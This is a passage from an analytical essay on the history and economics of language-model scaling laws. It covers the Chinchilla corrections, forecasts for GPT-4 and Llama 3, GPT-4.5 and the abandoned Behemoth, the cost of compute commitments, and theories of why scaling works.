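It is less clear how much the method of counting parameters mattered. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared six ways of counting and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. Tuning mattered far more. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not recover a usable law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. These results don't refute Pearce and Song, who asked what produced the 2020 slope, not how well a law fits. But all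 these explanations place the problem mainly in the smallest models, which were also the cheapest to train and the furthest from the runs that labs wanted to plan.

A small error in the slope fitted to small models becomes a large error in predictions for large ones. When compute increases a thousandfold, the best model size grows by a factor of 155 if the exponent is 0.73, but only 32 if it is 0.50.

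### The mistakes in Chinchilla's formula

Chinchilla's formula had errors too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 of DeepMind's runs by reading the positions and colors of the dots in a published graph. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got different constants:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They had first noticed that DeepMind's error margins were implausibly small. DeepMind had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers later confirmed that the cause was their fitting software stopping too early. It was meant to stop once further improvements became negligible, but they had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, which made every improvement look small. The researchers had also rounded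 β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflated the penalty for limited text by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The uncorrected formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The other two methods supported 20, as does the corrected formula. Having three methods protected DeepMind from a mistake in one of them. If it had relied on the formula alone, it would have trained a model of about 40 billion parameters.

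The correction also reduces Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from 0.057 nats to 0.026, or about 1.3% of the loss. The measured improvement on ordinary web pages was about 3.5%. The two percentages come from different text, but the gap suggests that the better optimizer accounts for some of Chinchilla's improvement.

The main finding has held up under other checks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, and that the 20-to-1 ratio held under all three. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the formula fits DeepMind's data worse than more flexible methods do, but those methods also imply that parameters and text should grow at nearly the same rate.

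### A mistaken rule and better models

The labs that trained giant models before Chinchilla had followed bad advice, but their models still improved. Training a larger model on a similar amount of text is a poor use of compute, but it still improves prediction. The corrected formula gives a loss on DeepMind's text of 2.01 for GPT-3's design, 1.99 for Megatron-Turing NLG's and 1.97 for Chinchilla's. Microsoft and Nvidia used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute for a small gain, while DeepMind got more than twice that gain with 1.8 times GPT-3's compute.

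*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) tested the Chinchilla rule on a different collection of text and found that about 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best ratio there too. It also found that large departures from this ratio raised the loss surprisingly little.

Training without Chinchilla's rule still wasted considerable compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the rule was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for a model on GPT-2's scale and 4 times for one on PaLM's. The second figure is probably too high. Putting PaLM's actual size and amount of training text into the corrected formula suggests that Google could have reached the same loss with about 1/1.7 of the compute, a saving of roughly 40% on the largest training run anyone had yet described.

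Kaplan and colleagues were right that loss would keep falling as models grew, which labs needed to know to decide whether a larger model was worth training. But they were wrong about how to balance model size against the amount of training text, so labs that relied on their work chose the wrong size. GPT-3's results could not have revealed the error. OpenAI had forecast its loss from smaller models that followed the same balancing rule, so the forecast could be accurate even if a different rule would have produced a better model. DeepMind settled the question by training another model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as it had used for Gopher.

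DeepMind published its rule too late to help much with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international group of researchers was already training. The group could not shrink the model, so it trained on 25 billion tokens beyond the planned 341 billion, according to *BLOOM* (2022). It had to repeat text to do so, and the total was still about a tenth of what the rule called for.

### GPT-4's forecast

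Victor and Holmes report in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI released the model the following March. By then, forecasting had become central to the project. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that a model this large is too expensive to tune by trial and error. The team therefore designed its training methods to behave the same way at every scale, so that it could do the tuning on small models and trust the results.

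To check this, OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models:

L = a × C^b + c

Here C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The formula OpenAI had used for GPT-3 had no such term. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team measured the loss on OpenAI's own source code, which it had kept out of the training text, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

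OpenAI made this prediction "shortly after the run started", without using any partial results. It was a real forecast, but it came too late to have been the reason for starting the run. The team may have had earlier, rougher estimates. OpenAI says the purpose was to increase confidence in the training. If the loss of a run drifts above the predicted curve, engineers have reason to look for a fault, and can do so before they have spent most of the budget.

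Outsiders can check little of this because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and hardware, citing competition and safety. The report therefore does not show how far OpenAI followed Chinchilla's rule or what it risked. Fortune (2023) reported that Pachocki attributed part of GPT-4's improvement to a larger model and more pretraining data.

OpenAI's contributor list names Pachocki as overall lead for pretraining and Brockman as lead for infrastructure. Both had worked on the Dota 2 bot. The list does not identify who committed the machines.

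One successful forecast is also a selected example. In late 2022 OpenAI began work on another model, Arrakis, which it later abandoned. Arrakis would have let OpenAI run ChatGPT more cheaply, and Victor and Holmes report that success would also have helped show Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could produce new models.

### How Meta chose 405 billion parameters

Meta published far more about how it planned a run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) starts from a fixed budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 120 times GPT-3's and 15 times PaLM's. The team had to find the best model it could train within that budget.

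It used DeepMind's valley method. Meta trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations, and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. The lowest points showed how the best amount of text grew with compute:

D ≈ 0.29 × C^0.537

Meta extended the fit to its full compute budget, nearly 4,000 times larger than its biggest test, and estimated that the best split was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The loss curves became flatter around their minimums as budgets grew, so a small error in the split would have little effect. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. That is about 39 tokens per parameter, roughly twice Chinchilla's ratio of 20, so the best ratio is not the same for every training run.

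The forecast was very sensitive to the exponent. Using 0.53 instead of 0.537 gives about 10.5 trillion tokens. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that Meta got the split between parameters and tokens wrong because the real loss curve is not exactly a parabola and many of Meta's test models were not centered on its lowest point. When they fitted the full formula to Meta's published data, they found that the parabola method had overestimated the best amount of text by about 60%. By their estimate, the best design would have had roughly 600 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

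Because the curve was so flat near its minimum, this mistake wasted only about 6.5% of the compute. Czech and colleagues value that at $1.4 million, which looks low. Meta reports that each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations a second, so the run needed about 26 million chip-hours. At Czech and colleagues' price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $53 million, and the wasted 6.5% about $3.4 million. A 600-billion-parameter model would have been more expensive to run afterwards, so Meta may have lost nothing overall.

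Meta also used small runs to choose its mix of training text. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model trained on that mixture would perform, and then tested the most promising mixture on a larger model. About half of the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and most of the rest was code. For the architecture, the team chose a standard dense transformer over a sparse design because it expected training to be more stable.

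Meta used these experiments to decide how to allocate its compute budget. Committing that much compute was the larger decision, since it was almost 50 times the amount used for Meta's largest previous Llama model and tied up as many as 16,384 GPUs. In the paper, which is credited to the "Llama Team", Meta takes this decision as given and doesn't explain who made it or what return they expected.

### What the forecasts left out

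Scaling laws could forecast a run's loss if it worked as planned, but not how many weeks failures would add. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* reports that Llama 3's training stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, about once every three hours, and that hardware caused 78% of the failures. Faulty GPUs accounted for 148 interruptions. Meta could prepare for such failures by saving copies of the model often and automating restarts, much as the OPT engineers had learned to do.

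Not all improvements carry over from small models to large ones. When Meta added practice questions from a school mathematics test to the last phase of training, the score of its 8-billion-parameter model rose by 24%, but that of its 405-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Lourie and colleagues found that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small models, even with very careful tuning. They recommend small-model experiments mainly for understanding how a design behaves as it grows.

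Chinchilla's rule also minimizes only the cost of training. A company that expects millions of people to use a model may prefer a smaller one trained for much longer, because smaller models cost less per answer. Meta, for example, trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, far more than is efficient under Chinchilla's rule.

Both companies also forecast some test scores, but these forecasts were more limited than their forecasts of loss. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. It said predicting them mattered for safety, and that it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large runs.

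## 2024–2026: larger commitments while the returns were disputed

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the largest model it had offered so far. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025) that it was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (Axios, 2025) suggested that it might instead be the end of an era, because bigger pretraining runs faced enormous costs, a dwindling supply of good data and diminishing returns. The disagreement continued through 2026, while AI companies kept raising their spending on computing.

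### Two years of work on GPT-4.5

OpenAI later published a conversation in which three of the people who trained GPT-4.5 described the project. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary with quotations, they had begun about two years earlier because they knew "a big new cluster" was coming. The cluster was therefore planned first, and the team designed a model to use its full capacity.

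The GPT-4.5 team aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Smartness has no unit, but *GPT 4.5*, an annotated set of quotations from the same conversation, includes the team's explanation that each whole number in the GPT series stands for roughly a hundredfold increase. Half a step is then a tenfold increase, presumably in training compute or its equivalent in better methods. OpenAI did not publish the model's size.

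The team prepared for about a year before starting the run. They did several "very large de-risking runs", test runs big enough to expose problems that small ones miss, and checked that the benefit of each planned change persisted as models grew. For the last six to nine months, the researchers designing the network worked closely with the engineers designing the computing system so that the two designs would suit each other.

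They still started the run with a list of unresolved problems, since fixing everything first would have delayed it unreasonably. No single cluster had enough compute. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team therefore had to train across several, which the software used for GPT-4 could not have handled. New hardware also fails most often in its first months. Early on, the team's status tracker showed the run ending in about two years, and that estimate fell only as the engineers fixed faults.

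One of those faults caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps, so it was easy to ignore. The team had several other open bugs with apparently unrelated symptoms, and its members voted on the likely cause. The correct answer, which got the fewest votes, was an error in a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library. OpenAI had written its own code for most operations and used PyTorch only for a few minor ones, but these relied on a part of the library that most people never use. Fixing the error resolved the other bugs too. As with PaLM's spikes, a scaling law could not have predicted this. The warning signs the team did see were also unreliable, since about half of those that looked really bad turned out to be harmless.

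The team said that it could predict the loss, that some changes made during the run helped more than anticipated, and that users liked the model much more than it had expected. It had not foreseen how the lower loss would change the model, which its members described as having more common sense and a better feel for nuance. But the team had just spent two years on the model and was unlikely to be its harshest critic. An annotation on *GPT 4.5* calls the model "not very interesting" and a nail in the coffin for scaling laws.

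The second judgment is too strong. By the formula OpenAI fitted for GPT-3, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, so a modest improvement is roughly what the scaling laws predict. There was little reason to expect another leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which came with a hundredfold increase in compute.

The commercial case against GPT-4.5 was much stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o and was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. In the technical paper released with the model, OpenAI described it as "not a frontier model", then deleted that line hours later. The project also took hundreds of people and, by the team's account, almost all of OpenAI's effort.

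The GPT-4.5 team also said that it had too little text for some kinds of data, whereas up to GPT-4 the main constraint had been compute. By DeepMind's formula, a larger model can only partly make up for a shortage of text. The team hoped to get more from the same text through a series of improvements of "10% here, 20% there". Matching a tenfold increase in text would take about thirteen gains of 20%, which would have to come from research and could not be bought from a supplier.

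### Behemoth and other models that never came out

Meta's largest model of the same period had a worse fate. When the company announced its Llama 4 family in April 2025, it described a flagship called Behemoth that was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters but was a sparse model, using 288 billion of them on each token. Meta said the family's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth read that much, its training took about

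6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations

or some 1.4 times as much as the largest Llama 3.

Meta had wanted to release Behemoth that April, at its first AI conference for developers. It released two smaller models instead and delayed Behemoth until June, then until the autumn or later. According to Capital Brief, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that training problems had hampered the model and that engineers were struggling to improve it. Staff questioned whether it improved enough on earlier models to justify a release. TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* adds that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team.

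Meta then set up a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, Meta had finished training Behemoth but had reportedly stopped testing it by the time the unit's leaders were discussing whether to drop it for a closed model. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it was competitive with the leading models on Meta's own tests, whereas critics had widely panned Llama 4.

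Behemoth was hardly a test of scale, because it used only about 1.4 times its predecessor's training compute. Either its sparse design or its troubled run could explain a disappointing result, and without the training curves, outsiders can't tell a bad return on compute from bad engineering. Some people still took Behemoth as evidence at the time that scale had stopped working. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University told the Journal that progress was "quite small across all the labs".

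Companies seldom publish those curves for models they abandon. Asked about Behemoth, a Meta spokesperson said, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically". OpenAI had earlier dropped Arrakis. According to *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, by the chip-industry analysts Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), Google silently canceled Gemini 3.5 Pro in the summer of 2026. This selective publication biases the record in favor of scale. If a company trains five large models and releases only the three that beat their predecessors, readers of its papers will find that a larger model was better every time. Information about the other two usually comes from unnamed employees, some of whom may be defending their own part in the project.

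### Whether pretraining still paid

Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly, but by late 2025 he had changed his mind again. In an interview with Patel that November, he said the age of scaling, which he dated from 2020, was giving way to a new age of research. He still thought large computers were useful, but he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models by itself. This was closer to his view in 2016, when he thought the field lacked key ideas. His own company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less computing power than the largest labs and therefore had more to gain if ideas mattered most.

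Amodei, who had the opposite interest, told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains". He also said that reinforcement learning, which labs now apply after pretraining, scales the same way. He cited other companies' published results, in which a model's score on mathematics contests was "log-linear" in the length of training, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks.

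Patel objected that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, and the comparison with pretraining does have a weakness. Kaplan and colleagues measured one quantity, the loss, over about eight powers of ten in compute. A contest score cannot go above 100%, so a straight line fitted to such scores must flatten fairly soon, and a lab must then find a harder test and fit a new line. A lab also cannot use a line for one kind of task to predict how much the model will improve at another.

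Amodei answered this last point by comparing reinforcement learning with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when broader training text made the model generalize better. Labs had started reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, then moved on to code and many other tasks, and he expected wider generalization to follow. He had a little doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The analogy is reasonable, but in 2026 generalization to much of that work was still a forecast.

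Better evidence on pretraining came in November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have only been pretrained. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and that of a recent model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics was about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-4 gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and the recent model about 47%, as a geometric mean over all tokens.

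Most of that fall was recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

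Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, saw this as confirming what he had been saying the year before, that pretraining had become boring but had not stopped working. He would still like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would bear directly on Sutskever's argument. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI got its gains by using more compute; if they lie well below it, much of the gain came from better methods.

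There are hints of both larger training runs and new methods. 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a report on a Chinese games site, cites Brockman as saying that OpenAI trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, the first time it had assembled so many. Meta had used at most 16,384 slower chips for Llama 3. Pachocki wrote that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" was conceivable as soon as 2027, which sounds more like new methods than more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

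The flat stretch before 2026 is also hard to interpret. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, the analysts at SemiAnalysis, where Kan and colleagues work, believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on base models of GPT-4o's generation. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss. If the analysts are right, OpenAI's loss barely changed for two years partly because the company was focusing on reinforcement learning, and not only because larger base models had stopped bringing gains. GPT-4.5 was the main exception.

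The measure is also biased, because OpenAI tests on its own source code. A training mixture with more code could lower the loss without making the model better at much else. Even so, a fall this large makes it very hard to argue that pretraining had stopped producing gains. The narrower view that size alone would no longer be enough may still be right.

The companies' latest statements mostly avoid choosing between the two methods. OpenAI said when it launched GPT-4.5 that pretraining and reasoning would "complement each other", and *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of its September 2026 model, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. At Anthropic, Kaplan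 argued in December that the pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Even larger runs seem to be planned. Kan and colleagues wrote in August that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model code-named Doug, and 3DM quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the next run might use 400,000 chips.

### Buying the data center before the revenue exists

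When OpenAI planned GPT-3, it had to decide whether one run was worth a few months on machines it could use for something else afterwards. By 2026 the harder decision was how much compute to secure, and labs had to make it much earlier. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so at the start of 2026 he had to choose how much compute Anthropic would have in 2027, before knowing what model it would train there or how many customers would pay for it.

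He gave the example of Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold in each of the previous few years, to roughly $10 billion a year. If that continued, the annual rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that believed this could order $1 trillion a year of compute starting then. Since such contracts run for years, he put the full commitment at $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. It would also go bankrupt if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the tenfold growth came a year late.

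His example leaves no margin, because the company spends all its expected revenue on compute. Elsewhere in the interview he described a more profitable business, which spends $100 billion on compute, half for training and half for serving customers, and earns $150 billion from the serving half. Compute then costs two-thirds of expected revenue. The table applies both ratios to his scenarios and leaves out salaries and other costs.

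| What happens by the end of 2027 | Annual revenue | Left after a $1 trillion compute bill | Left after a $667 billion compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth each year | $1 trillion | 0 | +$333 billion |
| Revenue 20% below forecast | $800 billion | −$200 billion | +$133 billion |
| Fivefold growth each year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$417 billion |
| Tenfold growth, one year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$567 billion |

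A company with a normal margin could comfortably survive the $800 billion case, but not a year's delay under either plan. When revenue is expected to grow tenfold a year, a one-year delay leaves it 90% below forecast, which is more than an ordinary margin can cover. This is why Amodei can expect extremely capable models within a few years and still decline to buy compute as though they were certain to arrive on schedule.

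Kan and colleagues think a company can get around the problem by renting out its spare capacity at attractive rates while keeping the right to take it back for its own researchers. They say Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are doing this. It is a good hedge if a company's own model disappoints while demand for AI stays strong. It would help much less if customers everywhere took longer than expected to start paying, because every lab would then be trying to rent out chips at once.

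Buying too little compute is also a risk. Amodei said the company has to serve its paying customers first, so research gets less compute if demand is higher than forecast. But he thought the last dollars spent on research added little. Raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70% gives it 1.4 times as much. By GPT-3's formula, 1.4 times the training compute lowers the loss by only about 1.6%.

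He also explained how a lab can lose money even if each of its models makes a profit. In his hypothetical example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year. As long as each training run costs much more than the last, investors have to cover the difference, which they will do only while they have confidence in the next model.

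Amodei accused some rivals of ignoring all this. They "have not written down the spreadsheet", he said, and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". He named no company, although The Decoder took him to mean OpenAI. He offered no evidence beyond his impression, and Anthropic, which spends somewhat less than some of its rivals, has an interest in describing this as prudence. A rival could have done the same calculations and assumed faster growth. So far the optimists have not been wrong about demand. Benjamin Todd, in his October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped*, counted $100 billion of combined annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July, more than forecasters had expected by the end of the year. That is little evidence of whether revenue will keep pace with the capacity ordered for 2028.

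Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this amount was tripling each year. At his figure of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the capacity built in 2026 adds $100–225 billion to the industry's annual costs.

### Who decides now

Researchers still choose a model's design, as Amodei's team did for GPT-3, but they now work within a budget that other people set a year or two earlier.

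Chief executives matter most in the available accounts. Amodei describes Anthropic's purchases as his own decisions, and Mark Zuckerberg would have had to sign off on any decision to replace Behemoth with a closed model. Boards presumably have to approve contracts of this size, but their deliberations rarely become public.

The owners of the chips have become much more influential. Google's researchers once competed with one another for computing time, but Kan and colleagues say they now compete with Google's customers, including Anthropic. They estimate that more than a fifth of the AI chips Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, on top of those it already rents. They believe that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has won the internal contest over chips, and they see the August 2026 overhaul of Google DeepMind's leadership as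 a sign of it. Their shipment estimates are probably more reliable than their view of DeepMind. They put its odds of ever again having the best model at zero, and a few months later Gemini 4 became one of the strongest models available.

Amodei said a lab first decides how much compute to buy and what share it aims to use for training, but customer demand then determines the actual share. A popular product can therefore shrink the next training run, at least until more capacity arrives.

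Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with roughly $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's October report *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Much of it is borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in the year, according to a November Reuters article on a Bank of England warning about the risks. Lenders can refuse to finance a data center or charge more for doing so, which limits the size of training runs two years later.

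Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That sum would cover less than half of one year's shortfall in Amodei's $800 billion example. Shareholders have no vote on training runs, but if they sell, Anthropic will find it harder to pay for its next data center. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

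## 2020–2026: attempts to explain why scaling works

Amodei acknowledged to Patel in 2023 that scaling was mostly an empirical fact, but he offered a guess at the reason, which he described as hand-waving. Text contains a few common patterns, such as verbs following nouns, and a long tail of rarer, subtler ones, so each tenfold increase in scale might capture the next stretch of the tail. He could not explain why the improvement was so smooth. He also mentioned that Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief scientist, had an explanation based on the dimension of a manifold.

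By then researchers had worked out both ideas mathematically, and others have since proposed more. A lab planning a run would want such a theory to predict the slope of the loss curve before anyone pays to measure it. The lab would also want it to predict where the curve flattens and which abilities the new model will have.

### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) published their explanation, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, in April 2020, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-3. They start from the idea that data vary in fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph of a clock may have a million pixels, but if only the two hands move, two numbers describe every possible picture. The pictures form a manifold, or smooth surface, of dimension two. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network finds the manifold behind its data, cuts it into small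 patches and makes a simple, flat approximation to the right answer on each patch.

The exponent follows from how the patches shrink. A network with N parameters can make about N patches. If the manifold has d dimensions and each patch has sides of length s, then N grows as 1/s^d, because halving the sides of a square takes four times as many squares and halving those of a cube takes eight times as many cubes. A flat approximation to a smooth curve misses by an amount proportional to s^2, and the loss grows as the square of the miss, or s^4. Putting these together gives

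loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

so the exponent is α = 4/d. In two dimensions, doubling the parameters would divide the loss by four. In 53 dimensions, ten times the parameters would shorten the sides of the patches by only 4% and lower the loss by 16%, which is the improvement Kaplan and colleagues had measured for language.

Sharma and Kaplan tested their formula, which predicts the scaling exponent from the dimension of the data, on small networks that learned to imitate other networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. It closely matched the results, and it also worked for a simple image classifier. For language, they took a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters and estimated the dimension from the distances between neighboring points among its internal vectors. The formula required a dimension of 53 to match the observed scaling, but they found at least 90. With 90 dimensions, the formula gives an exponent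 of 0.044, which means ten times the parameters would lower the loss by 10% instead of the observed 16%.

This does not refute the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit, and the loss can fall faster if the data have a simpler structure. But a lab could not have planned GPT-3 with a limit this loose. The measurement was also doubtful, because the method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions, and it gave a dimension of about 7 when Sharma and Kaplan applied it to tokens from a single passage.

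The theory did better at explaining why the trend lasts so long. When d is large, even a huge increase in parameters makes the patches only slightly smaller, so smooth improvement can continue over many orders of magnitude. In 2020 this was a reason to expect GPT-3 to still be on the curve, but it did not show where the curve would end. That also depends on how much text the lab has and how unpredictable the text is, which the theory does not specify.

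Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. With D examples on a manifold of dimension d, the distance from a new case to the nearest known one shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data also depends on 1/d. The relationship they found was much less clear in real image collections than in artificial data. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) proved a version for transformers and used it to predict language models' exponents for size and data. It left open how the dimension affects the exponent for compute, which is the one a lab with a fixed budget needs most.

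*On the origin of neural scaling laws* raises the more basic objection that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious manifold. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Sharma and Kaplan looked for the manifold among the model's internal vectors, which vary continuously.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Amodei's guess about the long tail closely resembles a theory that four MIT researchers had published a few months earlier. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, each of which a model either has or lacks. They also assume that models learn the most useful skills first, and that how often each skill is needed follows a power law.

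Suppose that 61% of predictions call for the most common skill, and that the k-th most common skill comes up 1/k^2 as often. The second skill then accounts for 15% of predictions, the third for 7% and the tenth for 0.6%. Suppose also that each prediction calls for exactly one skill, and that a model without it pays an extra penalty of 1 nat. The average penalty is then the combined share of all the skills the model lacks:

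| Skills learned | Average penalty (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

Each tenfold increase in skills divides the penalty by about ten, so the loss follows a power law with exponent 1. In general, if frequencies fall as 1/k^(α+1), the loss after learning n skills falls as 1/n^α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and α is the exponent for parameters.

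Text works differently from parameters because a language model must see a skill enough times to learn it. In the example, the hundredth skill is a hundred times rarer than the tenth, so learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much text. The predicted exponent for text is therefore α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. But in both the laws of Kaplan and colleagues and the corrected Chinchilla formula, the measured exponent for text is slightly larger. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theoretical model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

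Even so, the theory predicts fairly well how model size should grow with compute. Learning n skills takes parameters in proportion to n and text in proportion to n^(1+α), so compute C grows as n^(2+α) and the best model size grows as C^(1/(2+α)). Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for language, which gives C^0.48, close to DeepMind's result and far from the C^0.73 that OpenAI had published. The match with DeepMind may be partly luck because, as Michaud and colleagues point out, their theory leaves out the fact that larger networks also learn more from each example.

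The researchers tested the theory on real text by looking for individual skills in a language model. They took 10,000 tokens that a model with 19 million parameters had predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together tokens whose training corrections would change the model in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall as a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

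That agreement is too loose to be useful for planning. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 means an exponent between 0.04 and 0.44, so ten times the parameters could lower the avoidable loss by anywhere from 9% to 64%. Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually as models grew, not all at once. Michaud and colleagues explain this by supposing that several skills contribute to most predictions, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

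The exponents these theories tried to explain may also have been too low. Kaplan's exponent for parameters, 0.076, and the later 0.083 both come from fits with no constant for unavoidable loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows that including one nearly doubles the exponent for the models Michaud and colleagues used. Doubling that exponent would move their expected slope to about −1.17, closer to the measured value. Doubling Kaplan's exponent would lower the dimension that the manifold theory requires to about 26, even further below the measured 90.

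The same paper casts doubt on whether the data need to contain a power law. It describes small transformers trained to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with randomly chosen links. Their loss fell as a power law, even though neither the network nor the walks had any power-law structure. A power law of skill frequencies is enough to produce a scaling law, but other causes can produce one too.

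### Features that share space

One such cause could be how models store what they know. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the model's width. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, but the models described in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) have widths of at most a few thousand. Only as many directions as the width can be exactly perpendicular, so the model's representations have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

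Overlaps cause errors because activating one feature also slightly activates others. The geometry of high-dimensional space limits how small the overlaps can be. When many directions share a space of width m, their typical squared overlap is about 1/m. If these overlaps cause most of the error, doubling the width halves the error for a wide range of feature frequencies. When Liu and colleagues forced a toy model to keep only the most common features, the loss instead depended on the frequencies, much as in the theory of separate skills.

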